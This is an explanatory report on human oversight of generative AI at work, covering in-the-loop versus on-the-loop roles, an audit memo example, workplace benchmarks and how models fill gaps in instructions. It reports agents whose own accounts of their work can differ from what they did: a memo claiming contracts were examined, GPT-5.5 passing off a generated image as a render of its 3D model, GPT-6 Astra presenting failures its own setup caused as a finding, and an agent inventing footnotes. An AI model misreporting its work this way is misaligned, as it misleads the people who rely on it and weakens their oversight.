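# Human Oversight of Generative AI in Professional Work: Why Current Systems Still Need Correction and Steering

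## What it means to keep a person in the loop

In human-in-the-loop oversight, a person directs, approves or checks an automated system's work before anyone relies on it. The idea is older than current AI and has roots in aviation, weapons control and factory automation. In offices, the automated system is now often a generative AI model, which produces text, code, images or files in response to an instruction.

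In *Humans in the Loop*, Armstrong and Shah (2026) studied how more than twenty companies in healthcare, finance, retail and manufacturing experimented with generative AI. They found workers moving from executing tasks to supervising them, and compare this to machining, where machinists who once worked a mill by hand came to oversee a mill running a computer program. In some cases, customer service representatives now monitor a bot's conversation with a customer instead of holding it themselves.

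### How an instruction becomes an output

A generative model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which developers set by training the model rather than by programming it with rules for tasks such as writing a memo. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes the stages of training. During pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model's predictions are wrong. A text model predicts what comes next in a document, such as a news article, a piece of code or a forum thread. During post-training, developers refine the model by rewarding responses that people prefer and, in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, responses that are correct.

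According to Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a user's instruction goes into a document laid out as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, and the finished model continues the document by producing the assistant's part, one fragment of text at a time. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, holds that post-training changes how the assistant in the dialogue responds but not this basic procedure, though it is unsure how completely this explains its models' behaviour. Many current models also write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before the answer. These steps use more computing power but help on problems that break into parts.

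When a model drafts a memo, it works from its training, the instruction, and any attached files. A colleague writing the same memo would also remember a recent phone call with the client.

An agent is a generative model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a file system, a browser or office software. The model only produces output, and the software around it, called the harness (or scaffold), carries out the actions. If the output contains a request to open a spreadsheet, the harness opens it and adds the contents to the model's input, and the model continues from there. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer or the harness reaches a limit on time or steps. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* therefore treats a test of an agent as a test of the model and the harness together.

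Results also vary from one run to the next. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds on 75% of its attempts at a task will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³). On the same assumptions, the chance of at least one success in three attempts is about 98%. Part of a reviewer's value is the ability to tell good attempts from bad ones, which gets much more out of the agent than having to accept whatever it produces.

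### One memo, from instruction to signature

Suppose an auditor has to test whether a client booked its sales in the right year. She has forty contracts and needs a memo that identifies the ones with unusual terms, such as a right of return or delivery in stages, and explains how those terms affect when the sales should be booked. The memo is the deliverable, the finished work that other people will use. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, uses this kind of contract review as one illustration in its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) for audit firms.

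The auditor's first chance to act is the instruction, which includes the wording, the attached files and settings such as how long the agent may run and which tools it may use. The FRC treats faults in the instruction as separate from faults in the model. An instruction can conflict with its purpose, leave too much open, or come with bad supporting material. If asked only to summarise a complex document, a model may shorten every part by a similar amount, although some parts matter far more to the audit. And if the auditor attaches last year's memo for context but the client has since changed its standard terms, the model starts with outdated information.

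While an agent works, the user can steer it by answering a question, amending a plan or interrupting. For example, the agent might ask whether to include contracts that the client signed after the year end. The harness, the software that runs the agent, may also pause at set places, which the FRC calls control points, so that a person can authorise an action, stop the run or choose what happens next. A chatbot that returns a single answer can't be steered partway through, so the user would have to read the answer and write a new instruction.

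The auditor then reviews the finished memo and accepts it, repairs it, sends it back with new directions or throws it away. An agent usually reports on its own work, and the report can differ from what it did. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent whose last message may confirm the booking, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation. Similarly, a memo may list forty contracts as examined. To verify this, the auditor has to check the contracts themselves or the harness's record of which files the agent opened.

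Finally, somebody answers for the memo. It goes into the audit file, and the person who signs the audit (the Responsible Individual, under UK rules) relies on it. If a misread contract comes to light two years later, the regulator questions the firm and that individual. It is too late by then to fix the memo, but expecting those questions affects how carefully people work at the earlier stages. Armstrong and Shah describe a moral hazard in which a worker uses the model as a shortcut to produce work that looks impressive but contains errors or hides a lack of understanding. They propose holding the worker accountable, and suggest that employers plant errors at random and reward people for vigilance.

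### In the loop or on the loop

People use "human in the loop" loosely. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the term to several origins. In aviation, the person in the loop had to prevent unintended harm. In the debate over autonomous weapons, the person authorised consequential actions, and in machine learning, the person supplied labels and feedback for training. An office worker using an AI agent may now do all three in one afternoon. The FRC defines a human in the loop as anyone who "directs, authorises or reviews the system's actions or outputs at runtime" (while the system is in use).

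That definition covers people with very different powers. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose a sharper, causal test. A person is *in* the loop if no output can take effect without their contribution, and *on* the loop if the system produces its output by default and they can prevent, change or override it. Baum and Laux compare the first person to a gate and the second to a switch. The two roles are adjacent on an older scale of automation levels, where the computer acts at one level if a human approves and at the next unless a human vetoes in time. Baum and Laux argue that this small step on the scale is a change in kind. If the person goes to lunch, work that needs their approval stops, while work they can only veto continues.

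The auditor is a gate if the memo cannot enter the audit file without her approval. If the firm instead let the agent file memos directly and had a manager sample them at the end of each month, the manager would be on the loop. She would read the memos after they were filed, so her corrections would only improve later ones. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) applies the same taxonomy to a three-month study of similar periodic review, and its researchers expect such supervision to become more common in less critical work.

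One person can oversee a system in several ways at once. Baum and Laux imagine a car that waits for the driver's confirmation before it changes lanes, but picks its own route unless the driver overrides it. It also brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene, so the driver can only adjust the braking sensitivity beforehand.

An approval step guarantees only that someone clicked to approve. Baum and Laux use the word "oversight" only for people who have the preparation and the position to notice trouble and intervene. By their definition, a manager who approves everything unread is in the loop but isn't overseeing anything. They find the same contrast in European law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation concerns decisions "based solely on automated processing", so its wording could exclude a decision merely because a person was present in the process. Article 14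 of the AI Act requires effective oversight for high-risk systems.

Strictly, they place oversight *on* the loop, and treat someone who both approves and oversees as one person with two roles. Office work with generative models routinely combines these roles, since the auditor who needs the memo is usually also the person who checks it. Mitchell and colleagues observe something similar in agents, which ask their own users for approval as they run. Baum and Laux see a conflict in this, because a person whose action keeps the process moving has less distance from it and is open to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. Human-in-the-loop oversight in the full sense therefore requires that nothing takes effect without the person and that the person can detect and correct errors.

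People find it harder to detect a system's errors when they see the work through that system. Baum and Laux contrast a judge, who weighs a computed risk score against her own reading of the case, with a surgeon who sees tissue boundaries only through an augmented-reality overlay. An auditor who reads the contracts is like the judge, but if she reads only the agent's summaries of them, she is closer to the surgeon's position.

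### Three arrangements in organisations

Ozturk and Hartzel (2026), in *Beyond the Principle*, looked at how eight organisations, in regulated and unregulated settings, put human-in-the-loop oversight of generative AI into practice. They found three recurring arrangements:

- AI Recommendation: the model produces an output and the end user verifies it.
- AI-Supported Work: a person does the core of the work, and the model contributes within structured checkpoints.
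- AI-Led Workflows: the AI carries out a sequence of steps, while people supervise at gates and handle exceptions.

The auditor could use any of these arrangements for the contract memo. The model might list the contracts with unusual terms, and she would confirm or strike out each one. She might read the contracts and write the memo herself, then have the model search for clauses she missed. Or an agent might extract the terms, classify them and write the memo, stopping for her approval before it files anything and passing her any contract it fails to process.

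She knows the material much better in some of these versions than in others. If she writes the memo herself, she already knows the contracts when the model's suggestions arrive, whereas if she verifies a finished list, she starts without that knowledge. In the agent-led version, she sees only what reaches a gate or what the system flags as an exception. An error that leaves the output looking normal raises no exception, so it can pass through many steps before she has a chance to notice it.

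Ozturk and Hartzel link six characteristics of a task to the oversight arrangement that organisations consider workable for it, and conclude that uniform oversight fails. Their evidence is qualitative and concerns what organisations find workable, not how many errors are caught. Organisations also expect the arrangements to change. In the interviews for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), nearly everyone described a person in the loop as the current default, and many anticipated a move to people on the loop. One interviewee, speaking of the energy industry, wanted people in the loop at the start and expected to "incrementally release the human" as confidence grew. Whether that is wise depends on why the person was in the loop.

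### Why involve a person at all

The most familiar reason to keep a person in the loop is to catch the model's mistakes. The FRC sorts defects in model output into five kinds: fabricated information, omissions, distortions of meaning or emphasis, faulty reasoning, and inconsistencies. This reason depends on how particular systems perform at a particular time, so evidence can overturn it. If a new model misread one contract in ten thousand where its predecessor misread one in fifty, the case for checking every contract would be much weaker.

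A person is also needed because the model lacks information about what that person wants. Even a model with none of the FRC's five defects could produce the wrong memo if the auditor forgot to mention that her partner only cares about contracts above a certain value. Researchers call this underspecification, which means that the instruction omits requirements that matter, so several inconsistent outputs all satisfy it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes the person's job as not only fixing errors but also contributing context, preferences and expertise, and adapting the work when requirements change.

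Better systems could reduce the problem of missing information, just as they could reduce mistakes. An agent with access to the firm's files and correspondence might find the partner's threshold there, or ask for it. The need for a person is most likely to remain when the auditor hasn't yet decided what she wants and finds out by reading a draft.

Another reason to keep a person in the loop is that someone must be answerable for the result, and this reason could outlast the others. In *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), the statement accompanying its guidance, the FRC repeats that the human auditor is always accountable, whatever tools the firm uses. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* includes a stricter case from defence surveillance, where national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions and so rules out an on-the-loop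 arrangement, however capable the technology. A more accurate model would not by itself change such rules, though a legislature could.

Making a person answerable for work does not fully determine how much of it they must check, though. A Responsible Individual already signs audits that rest on the work of junior staff without redoing all of it. To answer for a result, a person needs authority over it and a sound basis for trusting it, but does not need to read every line. How much they need to check depends on how often the work is wrong and how often it misses what the client wanted, and researchers can measure both.

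## How much professional work AI completes unaided

How often an AI's work is good enough to use depends on which work researchers test and how they grade it. *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports that OpenAI's April 2026 model, GPT-5.5, won or tied 84.9% of the time on GDPval, where experts compare a model's work with a professional's. On the Remote Labor Index, a test of freelance jobs, the same model matched the professional on 6.3% of projects. Graders in both tests compared the model's output with a human's, so most of the gap probably comes from differences in the work and the conditions under which the model did it.

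The acceptance rate, the share of outputs good enough to use without repair, is the most useful number for deciding how closely to check a model's work. Several public tests approximate this rate for certain kinds of work, though none can give it for a particular office.

### Freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, built the Remote Labor Index (RLI) from jobs that clients had already paid for on the freelancing site Upwork. Its 240 projects span 23 fields, including architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. They represent over 6,000 hours of work worth more than $140,000, according to *Remote Labor Index* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

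The projects vary a lot in length. Scale AI gives a median of about 11.5 hours and $200. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports a much higher average of 29 hours and $600. One of the longest jobs, a 3D model of a set of earbuds with five product animations, took its freelancer 60 hours. The freelancers reported their own hours, but these correlate well with their earnings.

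An agent gets the client's brief and input files and works alone until it delivers. Three evaluators then vote independently on whether a reasonable client would consider its work at least as good as what the freelancer sold, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work meets that standard. Scale Labs, which runs the evaluations, reports 94.4% agreement between evaluators.

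When RLI came out in October 2025, the best agent automated 2.5% of its 240 projects, or about six. By mid-2026, the rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8%, or about 38 projects, for Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gave an early figure of 16.1% for Fable 5.) Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, so today's best rate is probably higher.

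Part of the rise came from better harnesses. The first agents had one hour per project, on machines that lacked much of the relevant software. The Center now allows up to 24 hours on a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and adds a second agent that criticises the work so the first can revise it. The models also improved. Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8 under the same general setup, although its budget was $150 per project instead of $50 because it costs more to run.

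Some failed projects look nearly finished. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with its emerald-cut stone swapped for a marquise-cut one. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier attempts, but on closer examination the Center found the prongs low-effort and the design unprofessional. In an architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator instead of rendering its 3D model, which was malformed and had no textures.

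### Office work with scattered information

Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data center research and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new hire, and one attempt at each task with no human help.

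Epoch graded the results with rubrics, or lists of criteria, that reflect what it expects of employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to AI. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average, and that Epoch would have rejected or revised every deliverable if a human had submitted it. A November update, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), covered newer models and found that none of the six in that round met the employee standard either.

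The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needed judgment or a feel for Epoch's style. For example, although Fable 5.1 had many samples of Epoch's graphics, its chart was so crammed with information that it communicated poorly. An Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple chart.

AA-Briefcase, a test from Artificial Analysis, is even harder. It simulates projects that last several weeks, and models must find the information they need in thousands of Slack threads, emails, meeting transcripts and data exports. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Fable 5 had the highest rubric score but met every criterion on only 3% of tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met even half of the criteria.

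Low scores also persist in specialist work. The research firm SemiAnalysis launched the GDPx benchmark in November 2026 with 206 tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, law, finance and biology. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first with 19.3% and Fable 5.2 second with 16.4%. Both are among the newest models available. Their scores understate what they can do because their safety filters block some tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, and a blocked task lowers the score as a failed one would.

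### Where models already match professionals

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026) is the best-known evidence on the other side. OpenAI chose 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output and based the tasks on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment maker prepares a quote that follows World Health Organization standards. In another, a supervisor at a private investigation firm turns two field reports into a report on an insurance claim.

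Models have improved quickly in blind comparisons with human professionals. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (September 2025) reported tests on 220 tasks in which experts rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than a human's 47.6% of the time. By February 2026 the top figure was 74%, for GPT-5.2 Pro, and GPT-5.5 later reached 84.9%. Of GPT-5.2 Pro's 74%, 60 points were outright wins rather than ties, so the experts usually preferred its work to that of an experienced professional.

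Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT (2026) reached a similarly favourable result in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They collected more than 60,000 evaluations of AI output from experienced workers, covering over 6,000 text tasks based on the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. For tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI's success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

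Mertens and colleagues also asked whether AI progress comes in "crashing waves", where models suddenly master a narrow set of tasks, or as a "rising tide" that lifts most tasks gradually. They found mostly a rising tide. If it continues, they expect models to succeed on most text tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. That projection is for "minimally sufficient" quality, a lower standard than matching a skilled freelancer, and covers only tasks that a language model can address in text. However, the latest measurements are from 2025, and models have improved a lot since.

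ORGWorld, a newer test that is closer to a whole job, simulates a nine-hour workday at each of 56 companies, with 15 simulated colleagues, nine workplace systems and a handbook of 29 documents. New tasks and events can arrive during the day. An agent passes a workday only if it completes every required duty and does nothing prohibited. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 passed 69.6% of the workdays and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models stayed below 20%. Passing more than two-thirds of the workdays is impressive under these all-or-nothing rules.

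Epoch's test contains some evidence against its conclusion that no task reached the standard. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Dropping tasks once models can do them makes sense for tracking what models can't yet do, but it also makes the conclusion partly a result of how the testers choose tasks. An estimate of how much of Epoch's work AI can do should include the chart task.

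### Why the scores differ so much

The tests differ in several ways at once:

| Test | Work and source files | What counts as success | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Research and writing in 44 occupations; only the necessary files | Experts prefer the output to a professional's or call a tie | 84.9% (GPT-5.5) |
| ORGWorld | Simulated workdays; company handbook | Every duty done, nothing prohibited | 69.6% (Fable 5.2) |
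| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting and law; many irrelevant files | An AI grader checks the answer against a rubric | 49.6% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) |
| GDPx | Specialist work in eleven fields | Pass or fail by default in law and finance | 19.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| RLI | Freelance projects, mostly multimedia; only the necessary files | Evaluators find the output at least as good as the freelancer's | 15.8% (Fable 5) |
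| AA-Briefcase | Projects of several weeks; thousands of scattered files | Every criterion met | 3% (Fable 5) |

GPT-5.5 probably does so well on GDPval and so badly on RLI mainly because the two benchmarks call for different types of output. GDPval mostly calls for documents and spreadsheets. RLI calls for many 3D models, videos and audio files, because evaluators had to be able to judge the projects by looking or listening. Models are generally weaker with these than with text, and an agent often has to operate graphical software to make them. RLI's desktop uses Linux, which can't run Photoshop or the design program Fusion 360, so agents use free alternatives that Brand and Burnham consider less capable.

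A weak harness can make a model look much less capable than it is. On ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, GPT-6 Astra scored 63% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a particularly powerful one, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026). Puzzles are very different from audit work, but Brand and Burnham suspect that weak harnesses also lower scores on tests of professional work. APEX-Agents gives its agents 79 tools, many of which wrap ordinary programming libraries that a model could probably use better directly. When a company gets poor results from an agent, the cause may therefore be its setup rather than the model.

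How much a model completes also depends on the source files. In GDPval and RLI, the model receives the information it needs and little else. In APEX-Agents, it has to find the relevant documents among duplicates, half-finished projects and another client's files. The top score on APEX-Agents has also risen, from 30% in February to 49.6% in June 2026, according to Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026). AA-Briefcase scatters the relevant facts even more widely. If the auditor from the earlier example hands over a folder with forty signed contracts, her task is like those in GDPval. It is more like those in AA-Briefcase if the folder also contains two superseded drafts and the side agreements are in a sales manager's email.

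Graders also judge different things. An expert who prefers the model's memo to a human's may have found mistakes in both, and a preferred memo that misreads a contract still can't go into the audit file. Brand and Burnham also point out that little is public about what keeps the experts from judging by appearance. Rubrics can be too strict, since a professional's work might also fail some of the criteria. GDPval's win rate could therefore overstate how much work is ready to use, while an all-criteria pass rate could make models look further behind people than they are.

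Partial credit can make the same outputs score much higher. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use described in *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 earned 54.8% with partial credit but fully completed only 20.6% of tasks. Treating the partial-credit score as the share of work that is acceptable would therefore overstate the number of finished tasks by more than a factor of two.

Strict grading doesn't always produce low scores, however. ORGWorld is graded as strictly as AA-Briefcase, yet a model passes most of it. One possible reason is that ORGWorld provides the organisation's rules in a handbook, whereas an AA-Briefcase agent has to piece the requirements together from conversations. The results also come from different models, Fable 5.2 and the older Fable 5.

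Finally, the benchmarks differ in how difficult they were meant to be. APEX-Agents used language models to help make its tasks harder, and SemiAnalysis picked fields where it expects the most advanced models to matter most. GDPval at least required tasks that seem to take substantially more than five minutes. None of these task sets is a random sample of what people do at work, so averaging their scores would not give the share of professional work that AI can complete.

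### The arithmetic of meeting every criterion

Suppose a memo has to meet 20 criteria, and a model meets each of them 95% of the time. If the criteria are independent, meaning that success on one doesn't change the odds on any other, the chance of meeting all 20 is:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

About 64% of the memos would need at least one repair, even though the average memo gets 19 of the 20 points right. The same calculation shows how a system can average 65%, as the leaders did in Epoch's test, without finishing any tasks. With 20 independent criteria, each met 65% of the time, roughly one deliverable in 5,500 would meet them all.

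When a model already meets each criterion almost every time, a small improvement greatly raises the share of memos that pass. If the model met each criterion 99% of the time, about 82% of memos would pass. For nine in ten to pass, it would need to meet each criterion about 99.5% of the time. A model that seldom finishes a certain kind of task can therefore start finishing it most of the time after a modest improvement. This is compatible with the rising tide that Mertens and colleagues describe, because they look across thousands of tasks, and sudden gains on single tasks at different times can produce a smooth rise in the average.

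In practice, criteria are rarely independent, because mistakes often share a cause. If the model works from last year's version of the client's standard terms, it will fail every criterion that depends on those terms. The failures are then concentrated in a few memos, and more of the others pass. In the extreme case, where each memo meets either all 20 criteria or none, 95% of memos pass. At the other extreme, the model makes exactly one mistake in every memo, with the mistakes spread evenly across the criteria, so no memo passes even though the model still meets each criterion 95% of the time.

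Criteria also differ in difficulty. A model that always meets 19 of 20 criteria but never meets the twentieth has an average score of 95% and an acceptance rate of zero. Hong and colleagues suspect that points from easier items inflate their own scores in a similar way. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to design feasible experiments.

A reviewer has much less work when the model's mistakes are predictable. If a model always fails the same criterion, she can go straight to that part of the memo and fix it, but if its one mistake could be anywhere, she has to check all 20 points. Both models have the same average score and acceptance rate, so she can't tell from either number how much work the review will be.

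### A failure that looked like a finding

In one of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment evaluating other AI models. It set the limit on how much text each model could generate too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. Astra then treated these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, although its own setup had caused them.

This mistake would be easy to miss because the runs did fail and the 22% figure was correct. A colleague who read only the write-up would see a clear result and might plan the full study around it. To catch the problem, she would have to look at the runs or know enough about the tested models to find the number suspicious.

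The Decoder describes a similar pattern on AA-Briefcase. Weaker models miss relevant files or return unusable results, while stronger models meet the obvious requirements but miss details that a person would notice only by combining several sources. The business professor Ethan Mollick, who had early access to Fable 5.2, considers it "almost" an artificial general intelligence, by which he means an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. But in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) still sees areas where it falls well behind people, and writes that these gaps are harder to describe because simple errors and hallucinations no longer explain them.

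If that is right, a higher acceptance rate doesn't make review proportionally easier, because the remaining bad deliverables are harder to tell from good ones. A reviewer could quickly reject a report with missing sections, but judging Astra's pilot experiment takes someone who understands it.

### Longer projects are not always harder

Giving a model the short jobs and keeping the long ones for people seems natural. Researchers often summarise a model's ability as a time horizon, the longest task it can reliably complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. This measure works well in coding, where models tend to fail more often on tasks that take people longer.

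The Center for AI Safety grouped the RLI projects by how long the freelancer had needed, and found that success rates were flat or rose slightly with length. Models take minutes to finish some digital art and coding that would take a person hours, but they fail at some jobs that a skilled professional does quickly, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game. The evidence is thin, because even Fable 5 succeeded on only about 38 projects and each group contains a fraction of them. A slight rise or fall could easily be noise, but a steep fall would probably have shown up.

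An earlier experiment at Epoch AI had similar results. *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes how a researcher there gave agents three of his organisation's tasks in February 2026. One was to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model, which he guessed would take a person several days. Another was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, which took him about two hours. The agents failed at both. On the copying task, one agent struggled to copy and paste the text, and another copied the text but invented the footnotes. He expected AI to master the website task first, with even odds by about late 2027, compared with mid-2028 for the copying task.

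Clark reports the opposite result for OSWorld 2.0, where scores drop sharply as tasks get longer. The two findings may not conflict. Agents on OSWorld 2.0 struggle most when they have to keep track of many items, resolve conflicting information or adapt to changed requirements, and longer tasks probably involve more of all three. A freelancer's hours on RLI often go into fiddly manual detail, which may take a model little effort. Length could therefore matter much less when it comes from manual work than when it comes from having more to keep track of.

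A manager deciding which tasks need human help would do better to ask how clearly she can define the result, whether the facts are in one place, and whether the agent has to work through graphical software than to ask how long the task used to take. By these standards, extracting the delivery terms from forty contracts is a good task for an agent, even if it used to take a junior auditor a week, but deciding which unusual terms matter for this client is a bad one, even if a partner could do it in ten minutes.

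### What a single instruction leaves out

In GDPval, RLI and APEX-Agents, the model receives one fixed instruction and returns its output. Brand and Burnham observe that people seldom work this way, and instead go back and forth to find out what the client wants, specify requirements and respond to feedback. The tests also leave out the wider business context, such as a company's policies or strategy.

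Scores from unaided tests could underestimate what a person and a model can achieve together. If the auditor could tell an agent halfway through that it has the wrong version of the standard terms, she might save a memo that an unaided test would count as a failure. People often get this kind of help. The Epoch researcher who tested the agents in February says that he usually gets lots of helpful comments on his own drafts, so one attempt without feedback is a stricter test than he normally faces.

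He therefore gave Claude Opus 4.5 two rounds of feedback on an article, about forty comments in all. The model added the missing graphs and links, but new problems appeared, and the text still had many inaccuracies. He decided he would rather rewrite it from scratch. This was only one article, and several newer models have since replaced Opus 4.5, but it shows that feedback doesn't always fix a weak draft.

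The scores may also overestimate how well AI handles a busy person's request. Freelancers assembled the RLI projects, and reviewers checked that the instructions and materials were complete. GDPval's tasks had five contributors on average and went through several rounds of review. Few office requests are prepared that carefully. Because the test instructions already explain what the client wants, the models fail mostly in carrying out the work. The tests were designed to exclude failures caused by incomplete requests, such as one from an auditor who forgets to mention her partner's contract threshold.

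## How a model fills in what an instruction leaves out

The freelance and office tasks that researchers use to test models come with more complete instructions than ordinary requests do. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and an AI research agent, and picked out 203 questions that the researchers reworded after seeing an answer. In 176 cases, the final wording contained information that the first had lacked. Of these first versions, 45% lacked a limit such as a period or a place, 37% lacked a precise technical term, and 33% lacked a preference about the answer, such as what it should compare. The sample is small and covers only questions that people chose to reword, so it shows what they tend to leave out but can't show how often they do so.

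An instruction is underspecified only if it omits something that matters. For example, a request for a memo rarely specifies the font, which is fine if nobody minds which one is used.

### From many possible outputs to one

A language model produces its output one fragment at a time. At each step, it calculates a probability for every possible next fragment, and the software running it picks one, usually with some randomness, so that likelier fragments come up more often. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its fragments. An instruction shifts most of the probability to outputs that fit it. But outputs that differ on something the user didn't mention can all fit the instruction, and the model's training largely determines how likely each one is.

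Suppose a user asks a model to summarize a contract with prices in euros and doesn't mention currency. The model might keep the euros in 95 summaries out of 100 and convert them to pounds in the other five. Keeping the euros is then its default, meaning what it usually does when the instruction doesn't specify. Either way, the reader normally gets the figure without a note that the model could have used the other currency.

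A model's defaults come from both main stages of training. Pre-training on existing documents makes its summaries resemble those that people have written. Post-training, which rewards the responses that people prefer, then changes how likely the model is to produce each kind of response. Models often open with an overview without being asked. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to post-training, since nearly all users want an overview. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) similarly argues that models answer ambiguous questions instead of asking for clarification because human raters prefer responses that seem helpful, which leads training to reward direct answers. Neither team trained a model to test its explanation.

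Wen and colleagues found more direct evidence that models fill gaps in an instruction with what they learned in training. They studied deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations, and checked whether each word in the agents' search queries came from the user's question, an earlier search or a retrieved document. When they removed limits such as dates and places from the question, a smaller share of the words came from the user, and a larger share came from none of the three sources, so presumably from training.

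### A contract summary for the finance director

Suppose a procurement manager attaches a PDF and types, "Summarise this supplier contract for the finance director." Her company has agreed to buy at least €400,000 of packaging a year for three years, starting in January 2026. The finance director is preparing the 2027 budget and wants to know how much the company still has to pay. He keeps the accounts in pounds. Schedule 3, which sets a yearly price increase, is missing from the PDF.

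She has left at least five things unstated, and a current model would probably handle them as follows:

| Left unstated | Likely default | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About a page, with an overview and bullet points | He asks for a shorter version |
| Which liabilities matter | The usual headings, such as payment terms, liability cap and termination | The minimum purchase gets one line among many |
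| Currency | Euros, as in the contract | He has to convert the figures, or mistakes them for pounds |
| Cut-off date | The contract as signed | The total includes a year that the company has already paid for |
| Missing schedules | Summarise the pages that are there | He budgets for a price that is too low |

If the model picks the wrong length, the finance director sees it at once and little harm is done. He can also see the currency, as long as the model keeps the euro sign. The choice of liabilities is riskier. The UK's audit regulator warns about models shortening every part of a document by a similar amount. A model that does this might give the minimum purchase no more space than the clause on where to send notices.

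The defaults for the cut-off date and the missing schedule would do the most harm. A summary that puts the total commitment at €1.2 million is correct for the contract as signed. But by the end of 2026 the company will have paid for the first year and only €800,000 will remain, so a budget based on the summary would overstate the commitment by half. The missing schedule would cause the summary to understate the commitment, because the price rises each year by an amount that was not in the model's input. Both mistakes would be hard to notice because every figure in the summary matches the PDF.

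The risk of a mismatch also grows with each default. If each of the five defaults suited the finance director 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would suit him in only 59% of summaries (0.9⁵).

### How often the defaults are right

Yang and colleagues measured how well models meet requirements that nobody has stated. They drew up 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Some requirements came from instructions that companies and users had published. A language model proposed others by brainstorming what could go wrong or by examining faulty outputs. The researchers then kept any requirement that at least one of three people picked as important.

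Each test instruction stated ten of the 20 requirements and left out the other ten. The selection rotated so that every requirement was stated equally often. The researchers checked the outputs of three models (GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B) against all 20 requirements, using short programs or an AI grader that agreed with human judgments 95.6% of the time.

In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement in at least 98% of its outputs. A requirement that a model met in 90% of its outputs would fall into the other 58.9%, so that figure is not a failure rate. On average, compliance was 22.6% lower when a requirement was unstated than when it was stated, though for one requirement the gap was 93.1%.

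The models met unstated requirements about format much more reliably than conditional ones, which apply only in certain circumstances, such as a warning about the weather when the trip falls in a rainy season. They almost always met the requirement in 70.7% of cases for format, but in only 22.9% for conditional requirements. In the contract example, length and layout are matters of format, while "say so if a schedule is missing" is conditional. The defaults are therefore less dependable for the missing schedule, which the finance director probably wouldn't notice, than for length and layout, where he would spot a problem immediately.

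Defaults also change when developers update a model. Yang and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3. After an update, the models met most requirements about as well as before or better, but compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly twice the rate for stated ones. For example, when the instruction didn't ask for text that readers could skim, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce it than the May version.

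This matters most to people who reuse an instruction. Yang and colleagues point out that someone making a single request needs only one satisfactory answer and can try again. But if the procurement manager saves her sentence as a template and runs it on every new contract, a model update could change her summaries even if no one edits the template.

### Why stating everything also fails

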